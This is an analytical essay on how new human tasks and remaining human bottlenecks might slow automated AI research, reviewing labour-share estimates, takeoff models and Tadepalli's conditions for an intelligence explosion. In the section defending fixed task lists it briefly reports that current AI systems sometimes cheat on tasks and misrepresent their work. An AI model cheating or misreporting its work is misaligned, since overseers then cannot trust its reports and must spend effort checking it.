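These figures are all percentage changes in labour demand or in labour's share of income, not the share of tasks that are new. A forecaster who uses 0.35% as the share of research tasks created each year is using the wrong unit.

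Reinstatement is also partly a residual, so it includes the effects of anything else that moves the labour share. If companies gain market power and raise prices further above their costs, the labour share falls and the method records displacement, even if no machine has replaced anyone. If they lose market power, the labour share rises and the method records reinstatement, even if no new tasks have appeared. The method also records displacement when labour-intensive work moves abroad. A forecaster could therefore mistake a change in competition or trade for automation or the creation of new tasks.

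Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge these problems and check the remainder against four other indicators of new work, including Lin's new titles and a list of emerging tasks that workers report. Industries that score higher on these indicators also show more movement of tasks towards people. This is decent evidence that the remainder contains real new tasks, but it can't confirm that the true rate is 0.35% rather than, say, 0.2% or 0.6%.

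The method also underestimates both rates because it assumes that an industry either automates or creates new tasks within each five-year window, but not both. If automation lowers an industry's labour share by 3% and new tasks raise it by 2%, the method records 1% displacement and no reinstatement. This understates the share of displacement that new tasks offset. If both true rates for 1987–2017 were one percentage point higher than estimated, for example, that share would be 79% instead of 50%.

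This matters especially for AI companies, where automation and new tasks arrive together within months. The same method could find no reinstatement in such a company even if half its engineers had moved to work that did not exist five years earlier. People who think new human tasks will slow AI can fairly argue that the national figures may miss a lot of rapid turnover, but they can't say how much, and the method also misses an equal amount of automation.

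### New tasks since the arrival of chatbots

The census titles stop in 2018 and the labour-share estimates in 2017. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, provide more recent evidence from Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including software developers, journalists and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

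Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, the share was about 17%. ChatGPT had been available for only two years, so new tasks seem to have appeared much faster than in any of the census data.

But this comparison is misleading, because the survey figure counts people with at least one new task, while the census figures count whole jobs. If the 17% spent a tenth of their time on new tasks, those tasks would take up 1.7% of all users' working hours after two years, or a little under 1% a year. If they spent half their time on them, the share would grow by over 4% of working hours a year. A forecaster who treats 17% as the share of work that is new will greatly overestimate the slowing effect of new tasks.

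The kind of new task also matters. Some tasks involve checking AI output for quality and compliance, or working out how to fit the tools into a workplace. Others involve drafting and generating ideas with a chatbot, which may not last as human work because the chatbot already does a good part of it. Most of the time that chatbots saved went elsewhere, with 85% of users reporting that they put it into other tasks in their job.

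Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for workers who had taken on new AI-related tasks. New tasks may have been offsetting automation, but after two years of chatbots it is at least as likely that both effects were still tiny. The survey also came before the agents that now work on their own for long stretches, so it may understate the current pace of both automation and the creation of new tasks.

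### How long new work stays with people

There is even less evidence on how long people keep new tasks before machines take them over, and the closest available evidence is on pay. Autor and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that new work differs from additional work of the old kind because it requires expertise that few people have yet. Younger and more educated workers are more likely to do new work, even within the same occupation. It also pays about 1.8% more than older work, after adjusting for occupation, industry, county and worker characteristics.

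This premium is smaller for older titles. People in titles added between 2000 and 2018 earn just under 5% more than similar workers in titles that existed before 1970. The difference is 1.6% for titles from 1980–2000, and people in titles from the 1970s earn slightly less than the pre-1970 group. For technology-linked titles, the premium falls from nearly 10% in the newest group to almost nothing in the oldest.

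The wage premium for new work seems to last a few decades. It would fade in the same way whether machines took over the work or more people learned to do it, and the researchers can't distinguish the two causes. The premium is also too small to suggest that new work has been much of a bottleneck. If a shortage of people with new skills had been holding up production, employers would have paid them far more than 2% or even 10% extra.

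Job titles also fade slowly from use. Autor and colleagues (2024) found that a new title typically appears 20 to 50% less often in books three to five decades after it enters the index. But employment in a job can fall much faster once a machine can do the work. The telephone created the job of switchboard operator, which employed people for decades. When American cities switched to mechanical exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80% within ten years.

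These long lives partly reflect how hard automation used to be. Somebody had to invent a machine for each job, build it and install it in one city after another. A forecaster who assumes that new research tasks will stay with people for twenty years is assuming that AI will take them over about as slowly. People adapted slowly too. Americans who held new job titles in 1940 were somewhat more likely than similar workers to hold one of the titles added during the next ten years. So some people do move from one new speciality to another, but these workers had a decade to do it.

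A census of workers includes only the new tasks that went to people. It omits tasks that machines did from the start, which Autor and colleagues note they can't measure. The historical rate therefore depends on both how fast new tasks appeared and how often machines were unable to do them, and AI could change both.

Suppose new tasks amounting to 1.5% of all work in the field used to appear each year, and people got four-fifths of them. The census would show new human work arriving at 1.2% a year. If AI made new tasks appear ten times as fast but left people only a fifth of them, that rate would rise to 3%. If it left people only a fiftieth, the rate would fall to 0.3%, even though new tasks were still appearing ten times as fast as before.

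## What compute-centred takeoff models assume about tasks

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. Models of takeoff usually treat research as a fixed list of tasks that AI gradually learns to do. Some models instead start when AI already does all the research. Neither kind includes the rate at which new human work appears. How much this omission matters depends on which part of the forecast someone relies on.

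### Effective compute and the share of tasks automated

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which set the pattern for compute-centred takeoff models, centres on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A company with twice as many chips and software five times as efficient has ten times the effective compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The model then needs a forecast of how much more effective compute AI requires to do 100% of the tasks than to do 20%.

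The rest of the model is a feedback loop. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. That share, together with the computing power available for AI workers and for experiments, determines how much research gets done. Research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute, but each efficiency gain is harder to find than the last.

Suppose that going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, the increase would take about four years. In the model it would take less time, because each newly automated task speeds up the research.

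A new human task could change this result in two ways. If it is harder for AI than every existing task, it raises the level of capability needed for full automation. If it is easier than the hardest existing task, that level stays the same, and the new task only slows progress towards it by making research depend on people for longer. Critics who say these models ignore new tasks seldom specify which effect they mean.

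With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Updated versions predict it in the late 2020s or early 2030s because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than those settings assumed, not because of anything to do with tasks.

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, models a similar loop within a whole economy. It distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can do (the extensive margin), which might rise from 50% to 60%, from the number of "digital workers" available to do them (the intensive margin), which might double while the share stays the same. Reinstatement would lower the automated share, but in *GATE* that share rises with effective compute. Epoch AI's documentation describes gradual automation of tasks that people currently perform, which leaves out tasks that people don't perform yet.

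In *GATE*, investment pays for computing power, more capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. By that logic, new human jobs outside AI research would speed up AI progress, because they would add to the output that pays for it.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, divides AI research into coding and "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It treats the two very differently.

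In the model, coding is a list of tasks. The share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People and AI are assigned to tasks in the most productive way. The elasticity of substitution between coding tasks is one third, so even if AI did half the tasks infinitely fast and people moved to the other half, coding output would rise only 2.8-fold. Coding output then combines with computing power for experiments.

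The model represents research taste as a single scale, on which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI replaces each person whose taste it surpasses, until nobody is left. The model therefore leaves out any kind of judgement at which people stay ahead because it differs from what AI is good at, and no such kind can emerge later.

The developers acknowledge both gaps. They think a more detailed model of how people delegate work to coding agents and review it would be more accurate than the standard list of tasks, but they had no finished version to use. They also say they don't really model how human and AI taste might complement each other. The first gap matters more here because directing agents is a new human task.

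The model's milestones are also easy to misread, because AI can reach one while people still add to the speed of research. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Suppose AI alone produces 10 units of research, the best people alone produce 2, and the two together produce 30. The AI meets this definition and can do research quickly without people, yet firing them would cut output by two thirds.

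In December 2025, the group moved its median date for full coding automation three to five years later than in its previous model. About two years of the largest shift came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The next revision was in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an under 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

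The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. One of their methods keeps only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The model predicted too little acceleration. If it had left out new human tasks that substantially slow progress, it should have predicted too much. This is modest evidence so far against a strong slowing effect. METR's estimate covers one company and is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Other errors in the model could also have hidden a slowing effect, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model was wrong.

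A recent change to the model lets its forecast reflect new tasks indirectly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began to anchor the model on coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers work with AI. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. If engineers spend part of the day supervising agents, a good measure of uplift already reflects that time. Extrapolating the trend assumes that new tasks will slow engineers about as much as they did during the period measured.

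The table compares how the models treat tasks. For each model, the last column gives the acknowledged limitation that comes closest to the omission of new tasks. For the two older models, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports this limitation.

| Model | Is the task list fixed? | Can new human tasks appear? | How do tasks combine? | What do the modellers acknowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
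| Davidson's 2023 model | Yes, many tasks in software and hardware research | No | The automated share, with computing power for AI workers and experiments, sets research input | They don't claim that it describes progress after full automation well |
| *GATE* | Yes, tasks that people do now | No | The automated share and the number of digital workers set how much work gets done | As above |
| AI Futures Project's model | Yes for coding; taste is a single scale | No | Coding tasks substitute poorly (σ = 1/3); coding then combines with experiments and taste | Delegation and review would be better modelled in detail |
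| Forethought's full-automation models | There is no list | Only before the model begins | AI does all the research | They assume no further human bottlenecks |

### Models that begin with full automation

Two of Forethought's reports leave out the transition. The first, by Eth and Davidson, is about AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Forethought defines this AI by the workers it can replace rather than by a list of tasks, so the definition covers new tasks too. If people invent a research task next year that AI can't do, AI won't yet meet the definition. In this model, new human tasks can therefore delay the start of the process but can't slow it afterwards.

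The second report, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates what happens after 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. This multiplies research labour by 900, but the median estimate is that software progress becomes only 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. The speed-up is smaller because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

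After the initial jump, each doubling of software efficiency takes a different time from the last:

$$\text{next doubling time}=\text{last doubling time}\times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here r is the returns to research effort, after allowing for the fixed computing power, and p measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If p is 0.3, doubling the labour makes research 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. Multiplying labour by 900 makes research 900^0.3, or 7.7, times as fast, which is close to the report's median of 8.

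The report assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. If p is 0.3 and r is 1.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. The first ten doublings, which raise efficiency roughly a thousandfold, take just under three months, and the eleventh takes under 6 days. If r is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes about 23 days. The first ten still take only a little over five months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace.

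Even when r is below 1, the jump itself can be large enough to compress years of progress into months, which people can overlook when they argue about whether r is above 1.

Human tasks would reduce the jump. If people still had to do a tenth of the original work, Amdahl's law would limit the rise in research labour to tenfold instead of 900-fold. With p at 0.3, research would then become only twice as fast instead of 7.7 times as fast. The simulation excludes such cases. It allows no pauses for people to understand new developments, make sure that AI is developed safely or assess legal risks, any of which could become substantial new human work.

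Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. Both probabilities apply only once AI has replaced every researcher, so the 60% is not the overall chance of an intelligence explosion, which also depends on how likely AI is to reach that point.

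### What the estimates of r can support

Davidson and Houlden use a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Some of the most-cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with gains in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r are between about 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding good results) and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

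Counting papers misses effort that spills over from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's own inputs. They estimate that the company's computing power grows at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85 (in continuously compounded terms). They give computing power two thirds of the weight, so combined research input grows at 1.15. Software efficiency grows at about 1.1, which makes r about 0.96, just below the tipping point. The true figure could be higher because this method omits academic research, which probably grows more slowly.

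Both methods let computing power grow along with the number of researchers. If only AI labour grows, Ho and Whitfill's simplest adjustment cuts every estimate to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. Whether that adjustment is right depends on the role of computing power, not on tasks.

Chan and colleagues take the higher estimates as preliminary evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, and calculate how fast one could be. Their equation for software quality A is

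$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is a constant, λ measures how much research speeds up with more researchers, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

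Chan and colleagues state that the result requires full automation, an r that stays at these levels, and no other bottleneck. They also say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly those tasks would limit progress.

The 17 months depend heavily on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is surprisingly high, since researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives λ a maximum of 1 when describing the standard model. If λ were 0.5 and r were unchanged, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months. An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't determine whether the acceleration takes one year or four.

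Ord also points out that the usual equations count only AI labour, and that they describe AI workers becoming cheaper and more numerous, not more intelligent. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, so those values are not directly comparable with the estimates above, although the threshold is also 1.)

The estimates of r partly account for new tasks. Human researchers have always taken on whatever new work their field required, and the effort in the historical data includes it. If new tasks made progress more laborious, the measured r is already lower as a result. But the data can't show what happens when AI does the old work and only people can do the new work, so the estimates can't settle the dispute over new tasks.

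### The case for a fixed list

One defence of using a fixed list of tasks is Korinek and Suh's point that new jobs only recombine much smaller tasks that people could already do. If so, a list of those smaller tasks doesn't have to grow.

Davidson's model and *GATE* both base the effective compute needed for AGI on estimates of the human brain's computing power. Any new task that people can do is already within the brain's abilities. So if the estimate is right, new tasks may slow the last stretch of progress towards AGI, but they don't raise the compute needed to reach it.

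The economists object that a list of old tasks gradually stops describing the work people do. The share of listed tasks that AI can do will approach 100% even if people are fully occupied with other work. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's argument from tiny, unchanging tasks, because the two sides describe work at different scales. But forecasters measure automation with surveys of engineers, coding tests and lists of recognisable research tasks. New tasks do appear at that scale, so Korinek and Suh's argument doesn't defend the forecasters' measurements against the objection.

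Even a complete list of small tasks can mislead if the proportions change. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Suppose each experiment used to need an hour of human judgement, and now also needs an hour of checking that the agent did what it reported. The list stays the same because checking is not a new task, but if only people can do either job, the same staff can complete half as many experiments. A model that fixes how much of each task research requires leaves out this change, as well as the opposite one, in which more reliable AI needs less checking.

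Epoch AI has proposed a list of research tasks, which it suggests using to survey researchers and to classify records of how companies use AI. If researchers spent a growing share of their hours on work that matched no entry on the list, that would be direct evidence of new human tasks, and a better basis for a forecast than census data on job titles.

Until someone collects such data, a percentage forecast should state the date of its task list. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model that predates the November update, gives a median date of late 2032 for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research. In most of its runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Suppose that in 2032 AI does 99% of the tasks on today's list, but a fifth of the work is new and only people can do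 it. AI would then be doing about 79% of the actual work.

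## How strongly the remaining human tasks hold research back

The tasks humans still do can limit the speed of AI research even if no new human tasks appear. Economists largely agree on how to calculate this limit, but their forecasts range from slightly faster economic growth by 2075 to a software intelligence explosion, mostly because they disagree widely about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

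### From Amdahl's law to a ceiling

Amdahl's law gives the simplest version of the limit. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

If people must still do 10% of the work at their old pace, research can become at most ten times as fast. Speeding up the other 90% a hundredfold already makes it 9.2 times as fast.

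The law assumes that every finding needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but researchers usually have some choice. If experiments are almost free and judgement is scarce, they can run fifty variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, to allow for such swaps in a formula for the ceiling, which is the most research that a fixed human staff and unlimited AI labour could produce:

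$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here L is what the human staff would produce alone, and α is the share of tasks AI can do, so 1−α is the share only humans can do.

If the human-only share is 10% and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the staff would produce alone. A factor of ten comes from moving staff who used to cover every task onto the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many hours. The other factor of ten comes from substituting plentiful AI work for scarce human work. If σ is 0, no substitution is possible and the formula gives Amdahl's tenfold limit.

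| Human-only share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 367 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone. Two forecasters who agree that people will still do 10% of the work can disagree about the ceiling by a factor of nearly 14, depending on whether they set σ at 0.3 or 0.61, both of which economists have used. As Tadepalli acknowledges, nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks, so everyone uses a figure from elsewhere.

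Real companies don't have unlimited AI labour, so they will stay below the ceiling. With a human-only share of 10% and σ at 0.61, AI labour worth 100 researchers for every human researcher raises output 68-fold. AI labour worth 1,000 raises it about 207-fold, well below the 367-fold ceiling.

The ceiling is low while AI can do only a small part of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If AI could do that 26% and contribute nothing to the rest, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only 2.2-fold at σ = 0.61. (AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the true limit is higher.)

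### Baumol's slow sectors

The economist William Baumol described a similar effect for whole economies in 1967. Industries that quickly become more productive, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018) and suggest that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

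Suppose a research group spends half its budget on tasks where AI raises productivity by 20% a year, and half on tasks where people raise it by 2%. Its output at first grows by about 11% a year. If σ is 0.5, the AI tasks take up only 9% of the budget by the time they cost a hundredth as much as the human tasks. Output then grows by less than 4% a year, even though AI still raises productivity on its tasks by 20% a year.

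This slowdown assumes that the slow tasks stay slow. If AI takes over some of them each year, they move to the fast group and growth picks up again. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* combines this continuing automation with the drag from the tasks that remain slow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, points out that the combination can produce nearly complete automation while growth stays limited. The combination also helps explain how economies could automate for generations while growing steadily, with labour and capital keeping roughly constant shares of income.

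### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, has since tried to quantify the argument. Tasks that hold everything else back are usually called "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) had a language model list the essential tasks of several American industries, using only tasks that already existed in 1950, and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. People lost about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in computers and electronics.

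With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines would still have become much better at the tasks they already did, but the remaining human tasks would have cancelled most of the benefit.

In their projections, automation speeds up research, which then speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do.

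Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where people must always do 5% of the tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 3.6 when σ is 0.3, and after that it grows only as fast as people improve. Tadepalli's formula gives 72 for the same share and the same σ. The results differ only because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the human tasks fixed, whereas Tadepalli moves the whole staff into those tasks, which multiplies the result by another 20. Anyone quoting a ceiling should therefore state whether people change jobs, which they can usually do within weeks in an AI company.

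The 2.5% figure would be a poor forecast for AI research because it describes an economy that needs kindergarten teachers and electricians, and AI research depends on neither. Jones and Tonetti label their draft preliminary, and the results rely heavily on the language model's judgements. For instance, they estimate that machines in private business improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that gap would shrink to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation were half their estimate.

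### How much of research AI must take over

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, the other Jones who co-wrote the 2018 chapter, applies the same reasoning to research and asks how much progress a fixed budget buys. The calculations mostly use a value equivalent to σ = 0.5, taken from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that compared the output of teams made up of different people. This is one of the few estimates drawn from research itself, but it measures how well people substitute for one another, which may differ from how well AI substitutes for people.

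Research budgets in the United States and other rich countries go roughly two thirds to labour and one third to everything else. If all the machines in that third became infinitely good at what they already do, research would become only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do half of those machines' tasks, with the rest left to equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, research would become 1.44 times as fast.

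Taking over human tasks makes far more difference. If infinitely capable AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research becomes at most 4 times as fast. The limit rises to 9 times if it takes over half, and 225 times if it takes over 90%. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of today's human tasks, however good it is at them. To reach that speed-up, machines must be about 100 times as productive as now if AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, but only about 10 times if it takes over 80%.

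Both sides can use these numbers. Millions of brilliant AI researchers would not make research ten times as fast if they could do only a third of what people do. But research could run at ten times its current speed while people kept almost half of their present tasks. The claim that people will still have important work to do is therefore a weak argument for gradual progress, unless it comes with an estimate of how much work.

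Benjamin Jones also argues from experience that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, while an economist working by hand would need a lifetime, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. The example is good evidence that enormous gains on a narrow set of tasks do little to speed up a field, but much weaker evidence about AI that takes over most tasks, which no earlier research tool has done. Jones accepts that the strength of bottlenecks depends on the field, and that superintelligent AI might multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

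### Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion

These ceilings apply at a single moment. AI companies are raising theirs by automating more tasks, so a forecaster also needs to know whether the ceiling rises fast enough. Tadepalli works this out for a company with a fixed human staff and fixed computing power for running AI researchers.

In the model, AI can improve in capability, which lets it do a larger share of the tasks, and in efficiency, which lets the same computing power do more work on tasks AI can already do. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the AI workforce keeps growing, but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce is divided among more and more tasks. A company with AI labour worth 1,000 researchers can never get more than 1,000 researchers' work out of it, however many kinds of task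 it can do.

Because ideas also get harder to find, Tadepalli asks what a doubling of cumulative research effort achieves. It must at least double the AI workforce, and it must also at least double the ceiling. Otherwise, the next round of progress costs more than the last one paid for. As ratios of observable growth rates, the two conditions are

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}>1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}>1$$

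Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks and g_R is the growth rate of research labour during the period measured. The efficiency returns, r_E, correspond to the r that other forecasters estimate, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, r_C, measure how quickly the human bottleneck eases.

Progress can explode in this model even though AI never automates everything. The human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so people always have something essential to do. Whether progress explodes depends on how fast that share falls.

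### From task lengths to the human-only share

There is no public record of how the human-only share of AI research has changed, so Tadepalli infers it from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR regularly estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days.

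Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human-only share is then the fraction of working hours that people spend on longer tasks. To calculate it, Tadepalli assumes that task lengths above a few hours follow a Pareto distribution, the pattern often used for incomes and city sizes, in which a few very large cases make up much of the total. The share of hours in tasks longer than T is then proportional to T^(−k), where a higher k means fewer very long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of whatever work is left:

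$$1-2^{-k}$$

The baseline value of k is 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people do 50% of the work before a doubling, they do about 20% after it and 8% after the next.

Part of the growth in time horizons came from bigger computers, which wouldn't contribute to an explosion on fixed hardware. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. In continuously compounded terms, the horizon grew by 1.93 a year, so software alone makes the human-only share shrink at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16 (about 69% a year). Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year). With σ at 0.61, the capability condition requires the share to shrink at a rate of (1 − 0.61) × 0.86, or 0.34 (about 28% a year). Dividing the software-only rate by the required rate gives capability returns of 3.45, using unrounded figures.

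In Jones and Tonetti's data, the computer industry automated fastest, at 4.2% of its remaining human tasks a year. In Tadepalli's formula, that rate would give capability returns of about 0.13, far below the threshold. Changing only σ, to Jones and Tonetti's lower value of 0.3, would reduce Tadepalli's returns from 3.45 to 1.92. The economists therefore disagree mainly about how fast automation will go, and much less about how strong the bottlenecks are.

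The efficiency estimate is a weighted average of four sources. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. By this measure, AI became about 3.2 times as efficient each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score reflects more than algorithmic efficiency because it measures total cost. The other half is split equally among three studies of training efficiency, one of which finds much slower progress. The average growth rate is 0.92, and dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Using the science test alone would have given 1.36.

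### The simulated results

Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty by running 200,000 simulations, each with randomly drawn inputs. The 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations.

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and Tadepalli says explicitly that it is not the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, and other reasonable ranges would give a different number. The breakdown of which condition fails is more informative. In 37% of the draws, AI takes over human tasks fast enough, and only slow efficiency growth prevents an explosion. Human tasks are the sole obstacle in 7% of the draws, and both conditions fail in another 7%. At least in this model, leftover human tasks are less likely than slow efficiency growth to prevent an explosion.

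However, the headline figure of 3.45 is higher than the median draw of 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baseline values than above them. The capability condition still holds in 85% of the draws.

Even where human tasks don't prevent an explosion, they can delay it. Suppose a company has AI labour equivalent to 1,000 researchers for each human researcher, and σ is 0.61. Human tasks then limit research more than the supply of AI labour does until the human-only share falls to about 7%. If that share starts at 50% and shrinks by 69% a year, this takes about 21 months.

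In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result for the wider economy. In their model, progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

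The six-year figure assumes that people have already left software research, so it can't show that progress would explode while they still had essential tasks there. The separate finding about bottlenecks is relevant to that question, but Chan and colleagues treat it as indirect evidence because the model includes advances in hardware as well as software. Tadepalli's calculation is a closer test because it holds hardware fixed.

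### How much weight the task-length data can bear

The estimate of k rests on very few tasks. Tadepalli starts with the 96 tasks in METR's collection that skilled people have completed under timed conditions, but fits the Pareto curve only to the 15 that take longer than four hours. Three quarters of the 96 take less than 1.3 hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. If the curve starts at one hour instead of four, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52, and each doubling of the time horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

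The sample also has few long tasks. METR's collection includes 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured times, and Tadepalli leaves out the rest. Leaving them out makes k look higher than it is, so the human-only share seems to shrink faster than it does.

A simple check supports this concern. If task lengths followed a Pareto distribution, k measured by hours would be exactly 1 lower than k measured by number of tasks, because long tasks contain more of the hours. In METR's data, k is 1.74 by number and 1.31 by hours, a gap of only 0.43. With 15 tasks, the small gap could be partly chance, but a sample missing the longest tasks would also produce one.

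The same conversion gives a much less favourable result for GDPval, another dataset that Tadepalli mentions. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including projects of up to 605 hours. Its index by number of tasks is 1.34, which would mean a k of 0.34 by hours. Tadepalli doesn't make this conversion and warns that the published figure isn't directly comparable with the baseline. Most of the occupations are also far from AI research. But GDPval includes long projects, which METR's timed tasks lack. The table shows how the capability returns depend on k and σ when the other inputs stay at their baseline values.

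| Value of k | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 (METR tasks above four hours) | 1.35 | 1.92 | 2.69 | 3.45 |
| 0.52 (METR tasks above one hour) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| 0.34 (converted from GDPval) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

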